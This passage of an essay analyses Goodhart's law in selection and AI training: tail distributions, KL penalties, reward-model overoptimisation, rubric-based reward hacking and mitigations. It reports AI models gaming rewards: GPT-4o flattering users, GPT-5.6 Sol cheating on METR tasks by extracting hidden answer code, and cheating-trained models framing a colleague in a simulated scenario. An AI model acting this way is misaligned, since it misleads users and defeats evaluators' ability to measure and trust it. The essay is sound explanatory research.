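Across all applicants, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.71, and both this and the variance of the errors are almost the same as with ordinary luck. A chain that validated its test by checking that correlation could not tell which situation it was in, although hiring the top 1% works well with ordinary luck and is useless here.

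### Thin tails and heavy tails

The trick never adds more than 10 points, but other errors may have no upper limit. The effect of selecting for high scores then depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Normally distributed errors have thin tails, while errors that follow a power law have heavy ones, because doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed number.

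El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how the tail of the error distribution affects selection when errors are independent of quality. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the measure further no longer helps the true goal, and *strong* when it harms that goal. In several of their cases, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so applicants chosen at random average 0.5. The table applies this set-up to three kinds of error, each with a typical size of about 0.1. In the power-law column, an error twice as large is a little under six times rarer.

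| Minimum score | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

To reach a score of 10, the worst applicant needs an error of 10 and the best needs an error of 9. With normal errors of this size, 10 is far less likely than 9, so the few who pass are almost certainly excellent. With power-law errors, 10 is only about 1.3 times rarer than 9, so quality gives an applicant hardly any advantage. Exponential errors lie on the boundary between these cases, because once the cutoff is above 1, raising it reduces everyone's chance of passing by the same factor and the mix of people who pass doesn't change.

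The exponential case is weak in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's sense, and the power-law case is strong. But even then, average quality only falls back to 0.5, the same as if the chain had ignored the test.

If quality and errors both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, very high scores become excellent evidence of quality. This could happen if a few bakers were a hundred times better than the rest.

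El-Mhamdi and Hoang use their results to give a rough rule for how selective to be. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% may be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They derive the rule from the case where quality is bounded and errors follow a power law, and it would be far too cautious elsewhere. In one of their examples where quality also follows a power law, the rule would limit selection to about the top 1 in 256, but harm begins only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

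### When the worst candidates have the largest errors

Applicants who bake badly have more reason to look for a trick. If only below-average bakers use it, and 2% of them do, people scoring above 5 have an average quality of −0.8, which is worse than the chain would get by hiring at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the distribution of a score's errors depends on quality, raising the cutoff can make the average quality of those who pass fall without limit. In their example, errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but their tails are heavier where quality is lower.

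Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence more generally. They first let quality and errors be jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For a high cutoff *m*, the average quality of those who pass is approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives the earlier *m*/2. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the situation *benign* when quality keeps rising even though scores become less and less useful for telling who is better among the people who pass. They conclude that dependence doesn't change this result when both tails are thin.

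Their proof assumes that quality varies more than the errors do. If the errors are larger and mostly favour bad candidates, raising the cutoff can lower average quality even when the tails are thin. For example, if *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the formula gives an average quality of −*m*/4, so each extra point on the cutoff lowers average quality by a quarter of a point.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where quality is lowest. Selecting for high scores then drives quality towards its minimum of 0, and surprisingly does so faster when the errors have a thinner tail. This is because a very large error is a sign of very low quality, and a stronger one when large errors are rarer. The effect of selection therefore depends on how errors relate to quality as well as on how thick their tail is.

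The 2024 paper classes power-law errors that are independent of quality as "strong", but the 2025 paper classes them as "weak" because it reserves "strong" for cases where quality falls to its minimum.

### Why a penalty for straying may not help

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human preferences. They build a *reward model* that predicts how people would rate an answer, then adjust the language model to earn higher predicted ratings. Because the predictions contain errors, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

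KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

Here *Q*(*x*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *x*, and *P*(*x*) is the same probability after training. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model has a 1 in *t*<sup>3</sup> chance of giving an answer with a reward above *t*. A new model could behave as before 99% of the time and give an answer with a reward above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gave an answer with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times, the average would rise at least as much and the divergence would be about 0.0003. A developer can therefore get an arbitrarily large gain in reward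 with almost no penalty.

If those enormous rewards come from errors, the answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although in their theorem quality returns to the starting model's level rather than falling below it.

With normally distributed rewards, the penalty works much better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of training, a divergence of *K* allows a gain of at most √(2*K*) standard deviations, so a gain of 10 standard deviations would need a divergence of at least 50. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has no upper limit and the errors are thin-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty raises quality without limit.

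The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad models with a low penalty exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together, which could still improve quality. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the failure the theorem describes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with *Rényi divergence*, which can penalise large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. For the two models in the example, the order-2 version gives about 11.5 and 18.4, so the penalty grows as the exploited answers get rarer. Using Rényi divergence limits how far errors can inflate the reward, but it does not guarantee better answers.

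Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result when they gave one of the models random text. They also searched for text with an unusually high reward, and the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The starting model was extremely unlikely to write this text. Using it for 1% of answers would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for a divergence of 13.35 from the starting model. A more powerful search might still find text that raises the average more for the same divergence.

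### Is harm the default for general-purpose AI?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strong Goodhart's law is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI if developers keep optimising it. They reason that a trained system always differs somewhat from what its developers intended, and that nobody can know how these errors are distributed because nobody can write down the true goal. In their view, avoiding harm requires the errors to have a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely because a system meant to satisfy complicated human preferences can go wrong in so many ways. They conclude that there must be a limit on optimisation, since developers can't locate the breaking point in advance.

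If the error distribution is unknown, neither developers nor critics can tell whether its tails are heavy or thin, so the uncertainty alone is not evidence that harm is likely. Calling harm the "default" therefore depends on the claim that avoiding it would require errors to have a thinner tail than the goal.

Harder selection can keep raising quality even when quality doesn't have a heavier tail than the errors. This happens, for example, when both are normal with the same variance. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are independent of quality and their tail is thin enough, selection can raise quality without limit, even if quality has a thinner tail than the errors. Having many sources of error doesn't by itself create a heavy tail. The sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, and the sum of a fixed number of independent errors has a heavy tail only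 if at least one of them does.

Maier and colleagues' argument is stronger if errors depend on quality, as they probably do in AI systems. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why hard optimisation can lower quality even when rewards look thin-tailed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and argues that the effect of harder optimisation depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality. In its simple example, training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had seemed predictive.

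Selecting for high scores may also fail when a system changes its surroundings. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it shows him, while the measure underestimates how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems.

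*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also argues for limits. It models a very capable AI system pursuing a fixed objective in a complex environment, and proves that catastrophe follows under certain conditions and that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. It also notes that most known examples of reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in a way its designers did not want, are benign. The theorem supports caution, but it can't show how often real systems meet its conditions.

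Developers can also learn something about the error distribution. They can see the scores, and thin-tailed scores make heavy-tailed errors less likely. They can also ask people to judge a sample of answers, as METR did with code patches. This may miss rare errors, since a random sample of 300 answers has only a 3% chance of including an error that occurs once in 10,000. Checking the top scorers is more revealing. In the bakery example, the first few applicants above 5 would almost certainly all have the trick.

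The theorems about tails mostly describe what happens as selection becomes stricter without limit, but developers stop at some finite point. The bakery's test is harmless in that limit because the trick adds only 10 points, yet a chain that hired everyone who scored above 5 would do no better than chance. Even a developer who knew that the tail was thin could therefore stop at a bad point. Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can reliably tell in advance where the breaking point is, but they have not shown that continued optimisation will usually pass it.

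## Do AI systems trained on proxies show the same distortions?

Since at least 2022, researchers have optimised language models well past the point where harder optimisation starts to do harm, so that they can locate that point. More recently, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT's model that had learned to flatter people, and outside evaluators could not reliably score another OpenAI model because it cheated so often on their tasks.

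### How a score shapes a language model

A language model first learns to predict text written by people. Developers next train it on examples of good answers, then usually apply *reinforcement learning*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this last step. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the developers score them and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

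Suppose a home baker asks the model why her loaf collapsed. A professional would ask how long the dough had risen and how it felt, and might then tell her in just one sentence that she had let it rise too long. The developers need a score that rewards that kind of answer.

They can start from human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a number *r* that predicts their choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

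1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, raters should prefer A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. A single number cannot record that a beginner and a professional would want different answers. Raters also have habits that a master baker might not share. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that people tend to give higher marks to answers that agree with them and to long answers, perhaps because length looks like thoroughness. Models trained on these ratings learn to pad their answers with repetition and elaborate formatting.

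Another AI model can do the rating instead. This is cheaper, but the trained model may then learn to neglect whatever the rating model overlooks. Automatic tests avoid questions of taste, but they work only where a program can check the answer. They usually ignore how the model reached that answer, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound proof that ends in the same number. Tests also miss much of what software maintainers look for in a patch.

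A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for a particular question, which an AI judge checks one by one. For the collapsed loaf, it might include rising time, oven temperature and the age of the yeast. Marking this way is closer to how an expert would do it, but someone has to specify in advance what a good answer contains, and tacit knowledge is hard to write down.

### The 2022 experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human raters would have been very expensive, so the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, treated the scores of a large reward model as the true reward. This "gold" model had 6 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy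 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

They optimised by reinforcement learning and by a method called *best-of-n*, which leaves the language model unchanged. The model wrote *n* answers, and they kept the one with the highest proxy score, much as the bakery chain picked the applicants who did best on its test.

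With both methods the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score continued to climb. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against a distance *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

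*α* reflects the benefit of optimising, and *β* reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The table uses invented values, *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
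| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, choosing among ten answers already gives most of the benefit, and losing all of it takes an enormous amount of further selection. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000 and the formula still held, which is better evidence for it than a fit to data they already had.

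Larger proxies were safer to optimise. In reinforcement learning, *α* was about the same for all of them, but *β* shrank steadily as they grew, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More training data also helped. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance, and going over the same comparisons four times did not improve it. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, though the larger model gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with. The main comparison covered only those two sizes.

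Ordinary luck cannot explain the fall in the gold score, because it would only have made that score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. The curves closely resemble those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulations, but that does not show that the cause is the same.

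The experiment measures how far a proxy model departs from the gold model it was trained to copy. But the gold model was itself trained to imitate human raters, whose choices may differ from what they would want on reflection. Gao and colleagues name this as the study's main limitation. They also warn that their formulas might fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

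### Later measurements

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. This study also relied on an AI judge, measuring true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from the dataset. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse, which suggests that padding was not the only problem.

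In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues reused the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. A larger gold model may be a better judge, but using one still doesn't show how closely its scores match what people want.

A reward model can also do well on a test and still be a poor target for training. Wang and colleagues describe research on reward models that reason in writing before they give a score. These models judged a fixed set of answers better than simpler ones did, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers used them to train a language model. A fixed set contains few of the strange answers that optimisation produces.

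The measurements cover only the systems that researchers tested, so they do not establish that the eventual decline is "a structural guarantee", as Wang and colleagues call it.

### Rubrics in medicine and science

Most rubrics add up the points for separate criteria, so an answer can make up for a serious omission with several trivial successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a route to reward hacking. Suppose a patient describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 1 point for each of ten minor details. An answer that covers all ten details but leaves out the ambulance scores 10 out of 15, though a doctor would call it dangerous. An answer that mentions the ambulance and four of the details scores only 9.

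In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI studied what happens when a model trains on such scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions. A cheap, error-prone AI judge applied the rubrics in some runs, and a stronger one in others. Three leading AI models then checked the same answers against the same rubrics. For each stage, the table shows the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

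| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge's errors were mostly ordinary. It accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for points that the answer only implied, or treated a mention of the right topic as enough. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as often.

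Using a stronger judge did not remove the problem of an incomplete rubric. The three leading AI models compared the medical model's answers from before and after training with that judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they judged the answers as a whole, without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

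The weighting of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. As training went on, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The researchers present the link between the rubrics and these changes as a correlation, and did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent them. They also ran each version of the training only once.

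It is less clear whether experts would agree with the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their three checkers with human graders in medicine and science, and agreement was about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, roughly the same as between human graders. But the graders were judging whether an answer met a given criterion. The researchers did not report asking doctors which of two complete answers they would rather give a patient, so the finding that the answers got worse overall comes from AI judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also measures reward hacking by comparing the training judge with a stronger one, and cautions that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

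HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, is the closest thing to an outside check in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. When the model was trained with the weaker judge, its HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, whereas with the stronger judge it improved to the end. By that measure, rubric training with a good judge helped. However, about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards answers for what they include, so a rising score cannot show whether a doctor would find the longer answers better.

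### When users liked the flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*.

OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But people sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A click records whether someone liked an answer at the time, but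 not whether they later regretted following the model's advice to leave a job.

The measures OpenAI used to decide on the release had the same gap, because none of the tests it required beforehand tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers, who assess each new model by talking to it, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

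The testers resemble the German bakery chain's regional managers, but researchers could check the managers' predictions against results from many stores, whereas the testers were right in a single episode. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy in that testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI does not say how often its testers have doubted a model that then caused no trouble, or estimate how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data. It called its explanation an early assessment, and it thinks that several changes that each looked beneficial may have done harm in combination.

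### Eleven hours or 270?

A model can exploit gaps in what people reward by flattering them, but it can also break the rules of a task outright. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it tried to measure what GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, could do. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The test had more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

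METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's test result depends almost entirely on how one scores the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
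|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success rewards the wrong skill. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

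The episode shows that a current model will cheat on a test, but it does not establish the cause. Training on flawed rewards is a likely one, since a model rewarded for exploiting a faulty test would learn to do it again, but METR did not examine how OpenAI had trained the model. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

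### What else does a model learn when it learns to cheat?

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of whether models that cheat on one kind of task also misbehave on others. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved badly elsewhere, for example by cooperating with malicious goals and taking actions that resembled sabotage. A teacher who alters answer sheets, by contrast, may be honest in the rest of her life.

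Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the main effect with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem. In most training runs the model learned to cheat, and by the end of those runs it did so nearly every time. They then put the trained models in simulated situations unrelated to programming. In one, a model working as a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Only the models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations.

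The effect largely disappeared when the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but in the other situations it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. A plausible explanation is that human writing associates cheating with bad character, so a model rewarded for breaking the rules may become more like the sort of person who cheats. A model that has permission to cheat is only following instructions.

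Permission may not always work. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit in the models tested. Jose and Stastny's own second experiment also shows how hard the association is to change. After they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults, it spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But this stated opinion was a poor predictor of how training it to cheat would affect its behaviour. After that training, it behaved worse in the other situations than the cheating models that had never seen the documents.

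These experiments used contrived tasks, and an AI model scored the behaviour. An ordinary coding exercise can be solved honestly, which gives a model less incentive to cheat, and nobody normally suggests a way to do so.

### How far does the comparison with workers go?

The medical model and the Amazon picker both gave more of what the score counted and less of what it left out, but probably for different reasons. The picker runs short of time and energy. A language model does not get tired, and adding another paragraph has no downside for it unless the score penalises length. That may be why conciseness fell more than any other quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. A doctor paid by the same rubric would presumably get bored and add far fewer disclaimers than the model. Nobody seems to have tested this. Offering a group of doctors a bonus based on the same rubric would directly test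 how similar the distortions are.

The comparison is also weak on motives. A Chicago teacher who changed a child's answers wanted to protect her school or her job. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that scores highly more likely, whether or not the model has anything like a wish for reward. Training therefore resembles value capture more than a bonus, because the change can outlast the reward. GPT-4o kept flattering people after its training had ended, and OpenAI had to restore the older version. This does not show that the model cared about approval, since a learned habit would have the same effect.

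Workers also differ from one another in ways that limit the damage. Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating affected only a small minority of Chicago classes, even though all the schools faced the same tests. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, once the model discovered cheating during a run, it ended up cheating almost every time. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the model, unlike the teachers, mostly could not raise its score honestly. Still, reinforcement learning is designed to make high-scoring behaviour more common, and a company then gives the same model to all its users. A flaw in the model can therefore affect every user at once, although the company can also withdraw the model for all of them at once.

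A model's training text includes a great deal of what skilled people have written about their work, including their complaints about shoddy work and cheating. Several of the experiments suggest that the model learns some of these standards. AI judges that did not use the rubrics found the medical model more accurate and concise before rubric training than after it, so the training reduced qualities the model already had. The effect of permission in Jose and Stastny's main experiment is hard to explain unless the model had learned that cheating is normally wrong.

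A model can know a rule and still break it. Some of the strategies that METR recorded as cheating were forbidden in the task. People also break rules they know, but professionals under pressure sometimes hold back for a patient's sake, as English emergency doctors may have done when they did not rush everyone. If a model holds back during training and scores lower as a result, the training makes it less likely to hold back next time. According to OpenAI, one reward signal had restrained GPT-4o's flattery, and that restraint weakened when the company added other signals.

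## What can be done when a measure cannot be made complete?

In the four-attribute bakery, a program that maximised output and minimised waste first helped the owner and then harmed her. She can't put bread quality and teaching into the daily score, but she may be able to change the score before the harm begins.

### Updating the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a rule for doing this. It uses the *sensitivity* of each attribute, which is roughly how much value the owner gains by spending one more unit of resources on it:

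sensitivity = (∂*U*/∂*s*) / (∂*C*/∂*s*)

Here *s* is the level of the attribute, *U* is the bakery's value to its owner and *C* is its use of resources. Value is the sum of the four attributes and resource use is the sum of their squares, so an attribute at level *s* has a sensitivity of 1/(2*s*). Output and low waste start at 3 and quality and teaching start at 6, so the first two are initially twice as sensitive as the others.

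In the simplest version of the rule, the owner scores only the most sensitive attributes, checks the bakery regularly and revises the score. Output and low waste were therefore the right things to measure at first. Raising such a score is guaranteed to improve the bakery near its current state, provided that the program wastes no resources and works slowly compared with the owner's checks. Improvement is no longer guaranteed once an unmeasured attribute becomes as sensitive as the measured ones. If the program takes resources only from teaching, this happens when output, low waste and teaching are all at about 4.62. The bakery is then worth 19.9, just under the maximum of 20.

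Another version reaches 20. In each round, the owner scores the most and least sensitive attributes together, and the program must leave the other two unchanged.

| Attributes in the proxy | Output | Low waste | Quality | Teaching | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Output and quality | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
| Low waste and teaching | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
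| Output and low waste | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Quality and teaching | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that the owner can't choose the next proxy without knowing the level of all four attributes and how much each adds to the bakery's value. The owner was using a proxy because she couldn't measure these things. She also can't easily tell whether the program has left an unmeasured attribute unchanged.

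The objection is decisive for anything that nobody can measure, but weaker for things that are expensive to measure. The owner can't have experts taste every batch, but she could pay for a tasting every three months and use the result to revise the daily score. She would still need a way to keep the quality steady between tastings. One idea in AI research is to penalise a system for changing the world too much in any respect, so that nobody has to list everything that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Such a penalty would also discourage some of the changes the owner wants.

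### Using several measures

If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science and art don't affect it. Manheim argues that even a rough measure of a neglected subject, such as the hours spent on art, reduces the pressure to drop it. But more measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. Adding a history test doesn't stop teachers from altering answer sheets, and it takes up more class time.

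Adding measures together can also hide what each one shows. Suppose poor pupils average 60 and rich pupils 80 in one town, while in another they average 55 and 75. The first town does better with both groups. But if 80% of its pupils are poor, compared with 20% in the second town, its overall average is 64, against 71 in the second. Manheim therefore suggests keeping some measures separate, although a manager with ten separate figures may not know which to improve first.

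AI developers can similarly train several reward models and compare their scores. Suppose three models give a padded answer 9, 8 and 2, and an honest answer 6, 6 and 5. The padded answer has the higher average, but ranking answers by their lowest score favours the honest one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a set-up like that of the 2022 OpenAI experiment, with a large reward model as the standard of quality. They made a quarter of the training preferences wrong to imitate disagreement among human raters. When they used the scores to pick the best of many answers, relying on the lowest score or penalising disagreement between the reward models almost eliminated the decline in quality. In reinforcement learning, these methods reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

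A later test by Eisenstein and colleagues, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), had less encouraging results. Groups of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the models had differed from the earliest stage of training. But language models still learned some tricks that earned undeserved high scores from every reward model in the group, because the reward models made similar mistakes. If human raters generally prefer long answers, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all reward length. Neth argues more generally that a set of proxies can't protect something that all of them omit.

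### Keeping the measure secret or random

People find it harder to game a measure if they don't know what it is. Taylor's team secretly gave the women inspecting steel balls batches with a known number of defects. English hospitals brought in extra staff for the period when the government measured waiting times, which would have been harder if the dates had been secret.

Manheim warns that secret measures tend to leak. Employees notice who gets the bonuses and work out why, and managers who are judged by the results may tell them. Secrecy therefore works best when the measure changes after each use, as exam questions do. Workers also need to understand the general aim, or they won't know what to work towards.

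The owner could instead choose the measures after the work is done. This prevents bakers from preparing for a particular measure, but lets her pick whichever figures favour her friends. Manheim suggests announcing a list of possible measures in advance and then only dropping or reweighting them afterwards. An outsider could make the choice.

Choosing at random which part of the work to reward avoids favouring either. The baker in the earlier example is happiest doing ten units of work and doesn't mind how she splits them between speed and care. Suppose the owner can measure care, but only through an expensive tasting. The owner announces that a coin toss at the end of the week will decide whether speed or care earns a bonus of 4 per unit. On average, a unit of either earns 2, so the baker does 12 units of work. If she puts all of it into speed, her bonus is either 48 or nothing. If she splits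 it equally, her bonus is 24 however the coin lands.

A baker who dislikes risk will therefore split her effort equally. The owner's gain is then 6 × 6 = 36, compared with 25 under a flat wage, and the owner pays for a tasting only half the time. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) analyse such schemes in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. The method does not help with qualities that the owner can never measure, and bakers may reasonably resent a bonus that depends on a coin toss. Manheim's suggestions are design advice, and he does not test them. He acknowledges that secrecy, late choices and randomness can all seem unfair.

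### Pushing less hard

The owner can also keep an incomplete measure and put less weight on it. Manheim recommends setting a standard to reach instead of rewarding every further increase. A salesperson who has already earned a fixed bonus has less reason to steal a colleague's customer. But a standard can also distort behaviour. Manheim cites a concern that after regulators limited the hours of airline crews, airlines scheduled staff as close to the limit as possible, so some crews may have worked more than before.

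Another option is to use the figures for feedback without attaching rewards. A count of loaves could show which baker should help a slower colleague. But other people may later use the number for something else. Schools in England test six-year-olds on phonics, the link between letters and sounds. According to Manheim, researchers developed the test to find children at risk of reading badly, but it soon became a way to judge schools.

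Neth proposes "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best available proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. The owner can do this without measuring everything, but she needs to know whether the bakery is improving overall. She could still lose slightly before she notices a decline.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) gives a method for deciding when to stop optimising a proxy if nobody can observe the true goal. The method requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, a measure of mismatch like the one in Baker's model of bonuses. Training stops once further gains on the proxy might reduce the true reward for some goal within that angle. This avoids a decline if the limit is correct, but a cautious limit can stop training while the true reward is still rising. The angle is also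 hard to estimate without knowing the true goal.

Judging by results is difficult too, because the harm may appear late or seem to have another cause. The first generation of spruce in Scott's German forests grew well, so a forester watching the timber would have seen no reason to stop planting it. If a bakery's sales fall, the owner may blame a new competitor when the real cause is bad bread. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers could see exactly where harder optimisation began to do harm only because they had built the standard of quality themselves.

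OpenAI could have held back the flattering version of GPT-4o only by trusting its testers' vague impression over favourable numbers. It could withdraw the model days later because it still controlled the system. Neth notes that stopping also depends on an AI system allowing people to switch it off. He thinks ensuring this is easier than writing a perfect objective.

### Relying on people's judgement

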